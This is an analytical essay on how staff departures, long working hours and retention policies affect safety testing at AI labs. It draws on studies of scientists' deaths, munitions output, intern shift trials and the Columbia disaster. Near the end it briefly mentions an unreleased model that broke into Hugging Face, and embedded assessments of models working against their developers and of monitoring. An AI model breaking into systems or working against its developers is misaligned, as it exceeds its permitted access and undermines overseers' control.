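The death of an eminent scientist can also help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, some after long illnesses. They used software that groups papers by topic to divide the scientists' recent work into 3,076 narrow subfields, then compared these with about 31,000 subfields of eminent scientists who had not died.

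The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the affected subfields, not counting papers written with those scientists, but other researchers published 8.6% more. Because collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, their decline reduced a subfield's total by about 2%, while the increase from other researchers raised it by nearly 8%. The net gain of about 5% could be due to chance, but the subfields clearly didn't shrink.

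The newcomers' work was also unusually good. The number of their papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter didn't increase. They mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier research, but they worked on the subfield's central problems.

Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous expert. Fewer outsiders entered a field when the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled funding and journals.

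The study measured the health of a subfield, not of the laboratory the star had led, so it doesn't show that AI labs needn't worry about losing their safety leaders. A field can thrive while the team that used to dominate it declines, and a company that needs a particular model tested by a particular date depends on its team.

### Staff turnover and company performance

Studies of whole companies cover far more workplaces but are worse at establishing causes. Park and Shaw (2013) combined earlier research and found a correlation of −0.15 between staff turnover and an organization's performance. Turnover therefore accounts for only about 2% of the differences in performance (the square of the correlation). Even that may overstate its influence, since people also leave because their company is failing.

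Resignations and mass layoffs were associated with worse performance, but dismissals of individuals had almost no relation to it. The Psychologist suggests that the benefit of losing people who were a poor fit may cancel out the cost of replacing them. This may not apply when a company fires someone for dissent, as critics say OpenAI has done.

Park and Shaw advised that "lower turnover is always better", but they also found signs that the harm does not grow in a straight line. *Collective turnover*, a later analysis of 159 studies, also found a curved relationship. The usual explanation is that the harm levels off as turnover rises. A company whose annual turnover rises from 5% to 15% loses many experienced people, while one that goes from 45% to 55% had few left to lose and has probably learned to cope. If this explanation is right, AI labs are in the range where the harm rises fastest,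 because career-profile data imply that they lose between 7% and 21% of their staff a year.

An average across companies can hide sudden losses in a small team, though. If four people know how a test works, a lab may hardly notice when three leave, then lose the test when the fourth does. *Collective turnover* also reports that departures lead to more departures and do more harm when managers leave too.

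Very little of this research measures safety. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) comes closest. It found a correlation of −0.12 between turnover and a category of outcomes that combines quality and safety, so faulty products are counted together with injured workers. The correlation is one of the stronger ones in the paper, but turnover explains less than 2% of the variation in those outcomes.

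### NASA and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. In August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organization and culture had contributed as much to the accident as the foam.

NASA and its contractors had cut the shuttle workforce by about 40% over the previous decade, and NASA had handed much of its oversight to contractors. It was also rushing to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screen saver that counted down to that date. Under that pressure, they tended to treat foam strikes as a problem for the schedule rather than for the crew.

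The clearest example of lost expertise came while Columbia was in orbit. Boeing, one of the contractors, had recently moved its damage analysis from California to Houston. The Houston engineer who estimated the damage to Columbia had used the damage-prediction software only twice before, and the piece of foam that hit the shuttle was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the software's test data. The result suggested the foam could have gone right through the heat-resistant tiles. His team discounted this because the software usually overestimated damage, and he didn't consult the more experienced engineers in California.

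Those engineers were still alive and he could have telephoned them, but the reorganization had broken the habit of using their knowledge. The same could easily happen at a lab that moves its testing to a new team.

Staff cuts only partly explain the Columbia accident. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so NASA had come to accept it. In 1986, before the cuts, NASA lost the shuttle Challenger after managers overruled engineers who wanted to delay the launch. The Columbia case therefore shows how lost expertise and a tight schedule can together hide a danger, but not how much safer the shuttle would have been with a bigger staff.

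### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic can keep working on AI safety, so the field loses much less than biology does when a scientist dies. The old employer, however, may lose almost as much as it would if the researcher had died. Most of the harm to inventors came from losing joint work, and confidentiality rules prevent former colleagues at competing labs from working together on unreleased models. The German purge is a closer comparison because most of the dismissed scientists emigrated and, as 小野塚 notes, almost entirely stopped working with the colleagues who had stayed.

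Some partnerships survive a change of employer. Jaravel and colleagues found that inventors often kept patenting with old teammates at different companies. AI researchers can also keep collaborating across labs when the work is public, as with a position paper that has authors from several labs. Partners can also move together, as Collin Burns and Jan Leike did when they took their working partnership from OpenAI to Anthropic.

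Resignations and deaths also remove different kinds of researchers. Those who quit because they had no computing power may already have been producing little. If so, their departure reduces research output less than the studies of deaths suggest. But the most important thing some of them did, such as persuading a manager to delay a launch, would not appear in a count of papers.

AI research moves much faster than biology, so a lab that loses a key safety researcher could see the effects within months. Among inventors, the loss built up slowly mainly in technologies where patents take a long time, and the harm appeared sooner but still lasted where inventing was quicker. It is less clear that the effects at an AI lab would last eight years, because the main questions in AI safety have changed so much since 2023 that a departed expert's ideas may soon be out of date.

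Departures do the most damage to research when they end long partnerships. Few people at the fastest-growing labs have been there long enough to form one, so most departures there break up partnerships that have barely begun.

If a senior safety researcher leaves and five regular collaborators each produce 10% less as a result, the lab loses the work of one and a half people. A good replacement makes up for the researcher's own work, but the collaborators' lost output returns only as the new team learns to work together. The 10% is a guess based on studies of researchers' deaths, and nobody has measured it at an AI lab.

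AI systems now do part of the research, which should make it easier to replace a colleague who mainly wrote code or ran experiments. They may help less in replacing a colleague who supplied good ideas or a collaborator of many years, who the studies suggest are the hardest to replace. If AI systems become good at those roles too, the findings about human collaborators will matter much less.

The finding about outsiders carries over least well to frontier AI. Azoulay and colleagues warned against applying it to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Frontier AI is similar. Anyone with a laboratory can enter a subfield of biology after its leader dies, and outside researchers can take up published alignment research that a lab has dropped. But they can't test an unreleased model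 unless the company gives them access, so if its testers leave, only the company can decide whether anyone replaces them.

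## Studies of long hours, output and mistakes

Even if nobody leaves, the 70- to 100-hour weeks that some lab staff reportedly work could make a safety team slower or more careless. No known trial has measured how such hours affect the quality of AI safety work. Studies of other jobs suggest that very long weeks often add little output, but that cutting hours without adding staff can make matters worse.

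### Munitions factories in 1916

When the First World War began, the British government suspended its limits on working hours in factories that made war supplies. Men there commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. In 1915 the government set up a committee on the health of munitions workers, and the committee's investigators collected production records from the factories. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) used those records to estimate how output depends on hours.

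His main dataset covers about 210 people in one large factory, most of them women, who did four different jobs making parts for shells. It contains 122 weekly averages, ranging from 24 to 72.5 hours. Most munitions workers earned a set amount per piece, so the factories kept exact records of output. The workers didn't know anyone would study them.

Up to 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. For weeks longer than 49 hours, Pencavel's estimates amount to this formula:

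output = *h* − 0.036 × (*h* − 49)²

Here *h* is the number of hours worked, and one unit of output is what a worker made in an hour of a shorter week.

| Hours worked | Output, in ordinary hours |
|---|---|
| 49 | 49.0 |
| 55 | 53.7 |
| 63 | 55.9 |
| 70 | 54.1 |

A worker who went from 55 hours a week to 70 therefore worked 27% longer but produced only about 1% more, which is less than half an hour's worth of extra output. A simpler curve that Pencavel fitted to the same data implies a gain of about 5%, still far less than the increase in hours. The formula isn't reliable for weeks of 80 or 100 hours, because no group in the data averaged more than 72.5. At 100 hours, it gives an absurdly low output of about six hours' worth.

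Part of the loss came from missing a day of rest. Long weeks usually included Sunday work, and for the same total hours, weeks with Sunday work produced about 10% less. Allowing for this, 70 hours over seven days produced an estimated 3% less than 55 hours over six days, while 70 hours over six days would have produced roughly 9% more. The data probably included few 70-hour weeks with a day off, so the 9% figure is uncertain, but a day off may matter as much as the total hours. The committee thought Sunday work raised output only for "quite short and isolated periods". If so, a one-week sprint before a launch is easier to defend than constant sprints.

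These hours were not assigned at random, and people who fell ill dropped out of the longest weeks. That left the hardiest workers in the data, which probably made long hours look better than they were. Patriotism may also have kept tired people working fast.

Other evidence suggests that output doesn't level off at long hours in every job. Pencavel also studied 43 women who did the heaviest work in shell-making, for 25 to 63 hours a week. Their output rose in a nearly straight line with their hours, although most of them worked less than 49 hours. soon.works' *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* describes a study of a modern call center in which a 1% longer day went with about 0.9% more calls.

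The economist John Hicks, whom Pencavel quotes, thought most employers had never imagined that they could shorten hours without losing output. That may explain why employers ask for long weeks even if the extra hours add little. The point of diminishing returns would be even harder to notice at an AI lab, which can't count good research ideas or correct safety judgments the way a munitions factory could count what it made.

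### Mistakes by tired doctors

Output figures leave out mistakes that nobody notices at the time, which matter more in safety testing than in most factory work. Pencavel cites a study of more than 10,000 American workers in which those who worked at least 60 hours a week had a 23% higher injury rate, after allowing for several other differences. Jobs with long hours may still be more dangerous for other reasons. Hospitals have produced more convincing evidence by assigning schedules at random.

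*Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared two schedules for interns, who are first-year doctors in training, in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. According to AHRQ (2004), the federal health research agency that helped fund the trial, 24 interns took part. Each worked the traditional schedule in one unit and a shorter one in the other. The traditional schedule was 77 to 81 hours a week, with up to 34 hours in a row, while the shorter one was 60 to 63 hours, with at most about 16 in a row. Observers followed the interns day and night, and two doctors who didn't know which schedule an intern was on judged each suspected mistake.

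Interns made 136 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in the unit for one day) on the traditional schedule and 100 on the shorter one, a 26% reduction. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates to high numbers* later gave the reduction as 36%, but that figure is the increase from the shorter schedule to the traditional one.

The difference was greatest in diagnosis. Interns made 24 serious diagnostic errors on the long schedule and three on the short one, a more than fivefold difference in rate. The rate of errors in procedures, such as inserting a catheter, didn't clearly differ. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that tiredness harms judgment more than practiced routines. If that also holds at AI labs, a tired tester could run every standard test correctly and still misread an odd result.

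Preventable injuries to patients were about equally common on both schedules. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in injuries, and colleagues caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient.

A much larger trial, iCOMPARE, seems at first to contradict this one. It covered 63 American training programs in internal medicine in 2015–16. About half kept a 16-hour limit on first-year doctors' shifts, while the rest had no limit on shift length. The share of patients who died within 30 days fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in the flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in those with the limit. The trial was designed to check that flexible rules weren't worse by more than one percentage point, and the results narrowly met that standard, with an upper limit of 0.93 points for the difference.

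iCOMPARE tested long shifts, not long weeks. As Children’s Hospital of Philadelphia's *Longer Work Shifts by Residents Don’t Raise Risk to Patients* explains, both groups had the same limit of 80 hours a week. Hopkins, in *iCOMPARE, what value does it add to resident duty-hour discussions?*, argues that the two groups actually worked about the same number of hours, so nobody should have expected a difference. He also objects that the one-point margin would have tolerated 2,646 extra deaths.

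His best point is that deaths are a poor measure of an intern's performance, because senior doctors, pharmacists and nurses all check an intern's orders. The findings of the 2004 and 2015–16 trials can therefore both be true. Tired interns may make more mistakes, and their colleagues may catch most of the potentially fatal ones.

The wider literature has the same split between strong and weak evidence. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* (Daitch, Poran and Leibovici, 2025) reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomized trials. In the pooled studies that measured deaths, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of a patient dying within 30 days, but the trials alone showed no effect. Many of the other studies compared patients before and after a rule change, so the lower odds could easily reflect general progress in medicine instead of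 shorter shifts. When Daitch and colleagues removed studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit outside surgery disappeared.

Very few trials have changed the length of the working week without also removing 24-hour shifts. The review *Healthy working time arrangements for healthcare personnel and patients* describes one that cut doctors' weeks from 56 hours to 48. Reviewers checked more than 400 patients' records and found significantly fewer errors among the doctors with shorter weeks. But only 19 doctors took part, and a 48-hour week is far from the hours that staff at AI labs report.

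### When shorter shifts made things worse

The leader of the 2004 trial later ran a bigger one, ROSTERS, and got the opposite result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) covered six children's intensive care units across the United States. Each unit spent eight months on a schedule with shifts of 24 hours or more and eight months on one with shifts of 16 hours or less, in random order.

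With shorter shifts, the doctors' average week fell from 68 hours to 62, they slept nearly four hours more a week, and they did better on tests of alertness. But serious errors rose from 79 to 97 per 1,000 patient-days. After adjusting for differences between the units and the periods, the researchers estimated the increase at 53%.

The most likely reason is that each doctor had more patients. In the 2004 trial, the hospital used four interns on the shorter schedule instead of three, so the workload stayed the same. In ROSTERS, the average number of patients per doctor rose from 6.7 to 8.8. Errors increased at the three units where doctors had the most patients to begin with, and fell at the unit where they had the fewest. Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, said that doctors at one site already had ten patients each before the change, and that adding a quarter more could push them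 to breaking point.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. The trial didn't assign workloads at random, and depending on how the researchers adjusted for them, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%, cut them by 26% or raise them by 32%. Shorter shifts also mean more patient handovers, which are another possible cause. But handovers increased at all six units, including the one that improved, and errors fell in the 2004 trial even though handovers increased there too.

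ROSTERS and the munitions records lead to different advice about staffing. Suppose a lab cuts the working week of its five testers from 70 hours to 55, leaving the team with 275 hours instead of 350. If the testers are like Pencavel's factory workers, they will get through almost as much as before, and the lab needn't hire anyone. If the hours it cut were as productive as the rest, the lab needs one or two more testers to do the same work. Without them, the team must drop some tests, take longer or hurry, and hurrying is roughly what the doctors in ROSTERS had to do.

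### Testing before a release date

Like doctors in intensive care, people who test a model before launch do not control how much work arrives or when. If a lab limits its testers' hours but keeps the same launch date and list of tests, their workload per hour increases, which could cancel the benefit of more sleep.

Whether longer hours help also depends on whether the list of tests is finite. Suppose a tester on a 55-hour week reads 1,000 records of a model's behavior, ten of which show signs of a dangerous ability, and spots nine of them. Suppose a 70-hour week raises the tester's miss rate from 10% to 13.6%, the same proportional increase as in the 2004 trial. If output follows the munitions curve, the tester reads 1,008 records but spots 8.7 signs. If output rises in proportion to hours, the tester reads 1,273 records and spots 11.

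Testers who work long hours can thus find more problems despite making more mistakes, but only if there is always more to read and they actually read it. If the team has a fixed list that it could complete in 55 hours, working longer only adds misses. Combining factory workers with interns is crude, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict its size.

An 80-hour week at a lab also differs from one in a hospital. The interns on the traditional schedule regularly worked through the night, whereas someone who spreads 80 hours over seven days works about 11.5 hours a day and can still sleep normally. The medical evidence applies most strongly to weeks of 90 hours or more, and to testers who stay up to finish before a launch.

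Colleagues may also catch fewer of a tester's mistakes than hospital staff catch of an intern's. A nurse can see that a dose is ten times too high, as one did in the 2004 trial. But if a tired tester writes a faulty program that makes a model look less capable than it is, the result looks like good news, so colleagues have little reason to check it. A lab could measure whether testers miss more as a sprint goes on by planting known flaws in a model and comparing how many they find at the start and at the end.

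Part of the argument for long hours in medicine also applies to AI labs. A tester who has worked on a model for three weeks knows quirks that a fresh colleague doesn't. Landrigan and colleagues tried to solve this problem in hospitals in 2004 with a standard handover form and an hour's overlap between shifts. The interns never fully adopted the form and some handovers went badly, but errors still fell.

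### Open-ended research

Researchers on long-term alignment problems don't work in shifts and usually have no launch date, so the question for them is whether long hours lead to more good ideas. The best-known evidence comes from Teresa Amabile of Harvard Business School, who asked people working on creative projects to keep daily diaries. The Harvard Gazette (2005) reported that she had collected 12,000 entries from seven companies and found that severe deadlines generally stifled creativity.

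*Are you more creative when there’s a deadline approaching?* (2012) quotes Amabile as saying that people were 45% less likely to have a new idea or solve a complex problem on days of the most extreme time pressure. She also described a "pressure hangover" that lasted two days or more. If that is right, one such day a week could affect three of the five working days.

Diaries can't establish whether feeling rushed leaves people without ideas, because a project that is going badly can cause both. Amabile also measured pressure rather than hours. Someone who works 75 hours a week on a problem they chose, with no deadline, may feel less rushed than a colleague who works 45 with constant interruptions.

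Having no pressure at all isn't ideal either. The Progress Principle's *Creativity, Innovation and Motivation*, a page about Amabile's work, says that low to moderate time pressure is generally best and that the rule about high pressure has exceptions. Amabile recommended that people who have to solve a hard problem quickly find somewhere quiet, fend off other demands and remember why the work matters. Many safety researchers already have a strong sense of purpose, but quiet is probably harder to find at a lab that holds regular crisis meetings.

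A later study, *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity* (Yu and Wang, 2022), followed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors. It linked time pressure to lower creativity through burnout, but to higher creativity when the pressure led employees to reshape their own jobs. Researchers who can drop a dull task when time is short may therefore cope better than testers, who usually can't skip a required test.

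Long-term research also continues after a sprint ends, so the time people need to recover must be subtracted from the hours they gained. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, returned to the munitions records with the hypothesis that a long week leaves people too little time to recover before the next one. A tester might reasonably accept a slow week after a launch, but a researcher who works 80 hours every week never gets one, and may not notice the decline without a rested period for comparison.

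For these reasons, constant long weeks are probably less worthwhile for open-ended research than a short sprint is for testing. The evidence is indirect, and some researchers may be exceptions, because alignment research depends on a few good ideas and a person absorbed in a problem may have one in the seventieth hour of the week.

Overwork may also lead researchers to leave a lab. Amabile told the Harvard Gazette (2013) that companies that keep pushing people to work faster may eventually lose their most talented employees. This is plausible, but it is her judgment rather than a measured result. The link remains untested even in medicine, where none of the 108 studies that Daitch and colleagues reviewed examined whether shorter shifts made doctors less likely to quit their training.

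## Measures to keep staff and to keep the work going

AI labs have mostly tried to keep researchers with money, while campaigners and lawmakers have tried to make it safer for them to object. Neither approach guarantees better safety work. A researcher can stay for the shares and never object, or raise a concern through all the proper channels without changing the decision. Some newer measures are designed to preserve people's knowledge after they leave, in written records, outside organizations or AI systems.

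### Pay offers and refusals

In June 2025, newspapers reported that Meta was offering signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At least seven people left OpenAI for Meta, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025). Sam Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, but the company still spent heavily to keep its staff. In August, The Verge reported that about 1,000 OpenAI researchers and engineers would get special bonuses in quarterly installments over two years, presumably so that anyone who left early would lose the rest. OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees (Fortune, 2026), or about $6 billion in total.

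Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers. It assigns each recruit a level with fixed pay and does not negotiate. Dario Amodei argued that someone Mark Zuckerberg happens to pick at random doesn't deserve ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. The policy also has a practical benefit, because raising one person's pay to beat an outside offer gives everyone else a reason to seek one. Counter-offers can also fail, as they did with the three Meta engineers who left for Anthropic anyway.

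Amodei said that far fewer people had left Anthropic than other companies. Burleigh supported this with Anthropic's 80% retention rate, but that rate covers 2023 and 2024, before Meta made its offers. Zeki's later figures, which imply that Anthropic loses about 7% of its technical staff a year, are better evidence that the refusal did no great harm.

They don't prove Amodei's explanation that his employees believe in the mission. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion when he spoke. A year later it was hoping to list at $2 trillion, according to Fore (2026), *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. A stake worth $3 million at the first valuation would be worth about $98 million at the second, ignoring dilution from new shares. Nobody could have been sure of that rise in 2025, but anyone who expected even part of it had a good financial reason to turn Meta down.

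Anthropic now tries to screen job candidates for motive. Interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted online that this would not make them happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. A former employee told Axios that the questions are suggested rather than fully scripted. Candidates can easily pass by lying, particularly now that the question is public and some applicants spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching.

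### Unvested shares

Labs give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in stages. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a new employee receives no shares for a year and then the first quarter of them at once.

Suppose a researcher joins with $4 million of shares that vest over four years. After one year she owns $1 million of them and would lose $3 million by leaving. If the share price then triples, she would lose $9 million. The amount depends on the share price and the time left to vest, not on whether she still thinks the work is worthwhile. If she has stopped believing in it, she may stay anyway and avoid any conflict that could get her dismissed before the next vesting date. She would count as a success in the retention rate, but she may be worse for a safety team than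 a vacancy, because she holds a post that could go to someone who would argue.

OpenAI has removed part of this pressure. It cut the wait before new employees receive any equity from 12 months to six in April 2025, and told staff that December that it was ending the wait altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), which also reports that xAI made a similar change. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal as saying that the aim was to let new employees "take risks without fear of being let go" before they received any equity.

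The company was probably thinking of technical risks, but the same protection helps a new tester who wants to delay a launch. At OpenAI's average of $1.5 million a year, someone dismissed after five months would have lost about $625,000 under the six-month rule. Most newcomers would have lost less, since senior staff raise the average. The change also reduces what people lose by quitting in the first few months, so it is more useful for recruiting staff than for keeping them. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after about four months and said he was two months short of his first shares, so the company apparently still had a six-month wait in 2026.

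A stock market listing changes these incentives. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so even vested shares leave them dependent on its goodwill. After a listing, they can normally sell vested shares freely once a lock-up period of around six months ends. Unvested shares still give them a reason to stay, but a weaker one if they are already rich. Fore reported that about 400 current and former SpaceX employees had stakes worth more than $100 million each when the company listed.

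A newly listed lab is most likely to lose its longest-serving staff, because they own the most vested shares. They also remember the most about its early safety decisions, and they may speak more freely because criticism can't reduce the value of shares they have already sold. A wave of resignations and blunt essays six months after a listing would look like a collapse of confidence in the lab's safety work, even if the only change was that people could now afford to leave.

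### DeepMind's non-compete terms

Non-compete terms keep people from joining rivals instead of persuading them to stay. California's courts won't enforce them, but DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly held some researchers there to terms of six to 12 months on full pay. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director then at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that every week someone from DeepMind contacted him in despair to ask how to escape.

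Such terms discourage some people from resigning and make the knowledge of those who do resign less useful to a competitor. They plainly harm the field as a whole when they apply to safety researchers, who may spend a year doing no safety work for anyone. DeepMind could exempt safety researchers, since it loses little if a rival's models become safer, but a good safety researcher also knows a lot about how Gemini works, which could help a competitor.

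### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Vox reported that anyone who refused could lose their vested shares. Employees who resign normally lose their unvested shares, but vested shares were pay they had already earned, and for many they were most of their wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. It removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from their promises.

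The threat probably worked even though OpenAI never carried it out, because departing employees could not know that it wouldn't. The small number of complaints from people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that the others were satisfied. That summer, Anthropic admitted it had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. In October 2024, it promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns.

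### The "Right to Warn" letter and California's SB 53

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms that bar criticism over risks, to let staff criticize the company openly, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. They argued that existing whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal.

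Safe ways to object are partly a retention measure. An employee who discovers that the company skipped a test but has no safe way to report it can either keep quiet or resign and speak out. If she resigns, the team loses the person who noticed the problem. A protected channel lets her report it and stay in her job.

California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Labs may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors and officers of reports every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed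 to a dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That rule could matter a great deal when the lab and the employee give different reasons for the dismissal.

SB 53 covers less than the letter demands. It protects evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, but probably not pretraining researchers such as Coxon. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. SB 53 doesn't protect them if they go to a journalist, or to an outside assessor such as METR, the kind of contact at issue in one of OpenAI's disputed dismissals of 2026. If a lab listed on the stock market, its employees would gain another protected route, because American law covers employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders. A tester could use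 it if the lab told investors that its safeguards worked and she knew they didn't.

Critics object that confidentiality still limits what staff can say. A researcher with an alarming but ambiguous result often needs an expert at another organization to tell her whether it is serious, and that conversation may break the rules. But labs do have secrets worth keeping, such as working attack methods, and an angry employee may be a bad judge of what is harmless. It is also hard to settle who should decide that the internal routes have failed. The right to go public is worth very little if the company decides, but letting the employee decide means the company has to trust every member of staff with its secrets. An independent body with security clearance could settle such cases, but the law does not create one.

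SB 53 is less than a year old and most reports under it would be confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell how well it works. The law would probably not have prevented the best-known resignations. Jan Leike's managers knew what he thought about computing power, and Zoë Hitzig objected to a policy that OpenAI had announced publicly. A reporting channel is most useful when the people in charge lack a fact, and it doesn't help an employee whose managers know the facts but disagree about what to do.

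### Time off, counseling and staffing

OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off in the summer of 2025. Wired reported that many had been working 80-hour weeks, and that one company leader warned them Meta would use the break to press them for quick decisions. A lab that gives its staff a break while its competitors keep working therefore also gives those competitors a chance to recruit them. One week off is unlikely to have had a lasting effect, and a year later the BBC published accounts of 90-hour sprints.

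Labs have published no measured results from time off, counseling or limits on sprints, so the evidence has to come from other employers. In *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* (2024), William Fleming of Oxford University compared survey answers from 46,336 workers at 233 British organizations. Those who had used resilience training, relaxation classes or well-being apps generally reported no better well-being than colleagues who hadn't. People may sign up for such programs because they are already struggling, which would hide some of the benefit. A relaxation class is also a poor substitute for treatment, so the study doesn't count against counseling for the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute who needed it.

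There is rare experimental evidence that changing working conditions can keep skilled staff. In *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (2024), Bloom, Han and Liang described a randomized trial with 1,612 employees of Trip.com, a Chinese travel company. Allowing people to work from home two days a week reduced resignations by a third, with no measurable effect on their performance reviews. The trial did not test changes to working hours, and a lab may have security reasons for keeping staff in the office.

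The obvious change for testers is to limit sprints, but the hospital trials suggest that shorter hours help only if each person's workload doesn't grow. One solution is for two teams to take alternate launches. With a launch every six weeks, each tester would sprint once every 12 weeks and could check and improve the tests in between. The lab would need more testers, and each team wouldn't know the quirks that the other had found in the previous model. Finding people who can do the work and training them before the next launch would be harder than paying them. Labs already pay so much for talent that a few extra salaries are unlikely to be an obstacle.

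### Written methods and published research

Written methods and published papers cost less than bonuses and remain when staff leave. OpenAI could rebuild its work on human feedback after the founders of Anthropic left, partly because they had published the procedure. But a document is useful only to a successor who can carry out what it describes. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, pointed out that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Results also depend on the software around the model, she said, and better software can make a weaker model beat a stronger one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), she added that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

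To keep using a test after its author leaves, a lab has to store the model version and the surrounding software as well as the instructions. Even then, the records will rarely include the author's reasons for distrusting a particular result. A good way to find the gaps is to have a colleague repeat the test from the records while the author is still there to answer questions.

### Outside assessors inside the labs

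Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have let staff of independent organizations work inside their companies. The labs present this as a way to earn public trust. It could also preserve knowledge, since an outside assessor who has followed a lab's testing for years will still understand it after the lab's own testers leave.

Anthropic has given six people from METR equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. It compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. METR can publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand and decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, which also frees them from the pressure that unvested shares put on employees.

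Altman promised similar access in September. The agreements OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are more limited. Transluce, a nonprofit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought the arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, looked a lot like contract work.

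| Assessor and lab | Staff and duration | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risk assessments | Anthropic decides which material to redact |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Free discussion only with approved employees |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, unpaid | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No published results on internal-only models |
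| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Misbehavior in one large training run, and monitoring | First assessment covers that run only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

An assessor cannot build up a lab's institutional memory in six weeks or four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, which would help if the same people return. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models is also serious, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The complete findings will go to OpenAI's board committee on safety and will not be made public.

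Assessors might also give worried employees someone to talk to without resigning. The Apollo agreement makes this difficult. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, though they can say when OpenAI has declined. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots", and noted that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

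Some critics think even Anthropic's arrangement is too weak. Before the arrangement began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to lab employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote that an accountant that close to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

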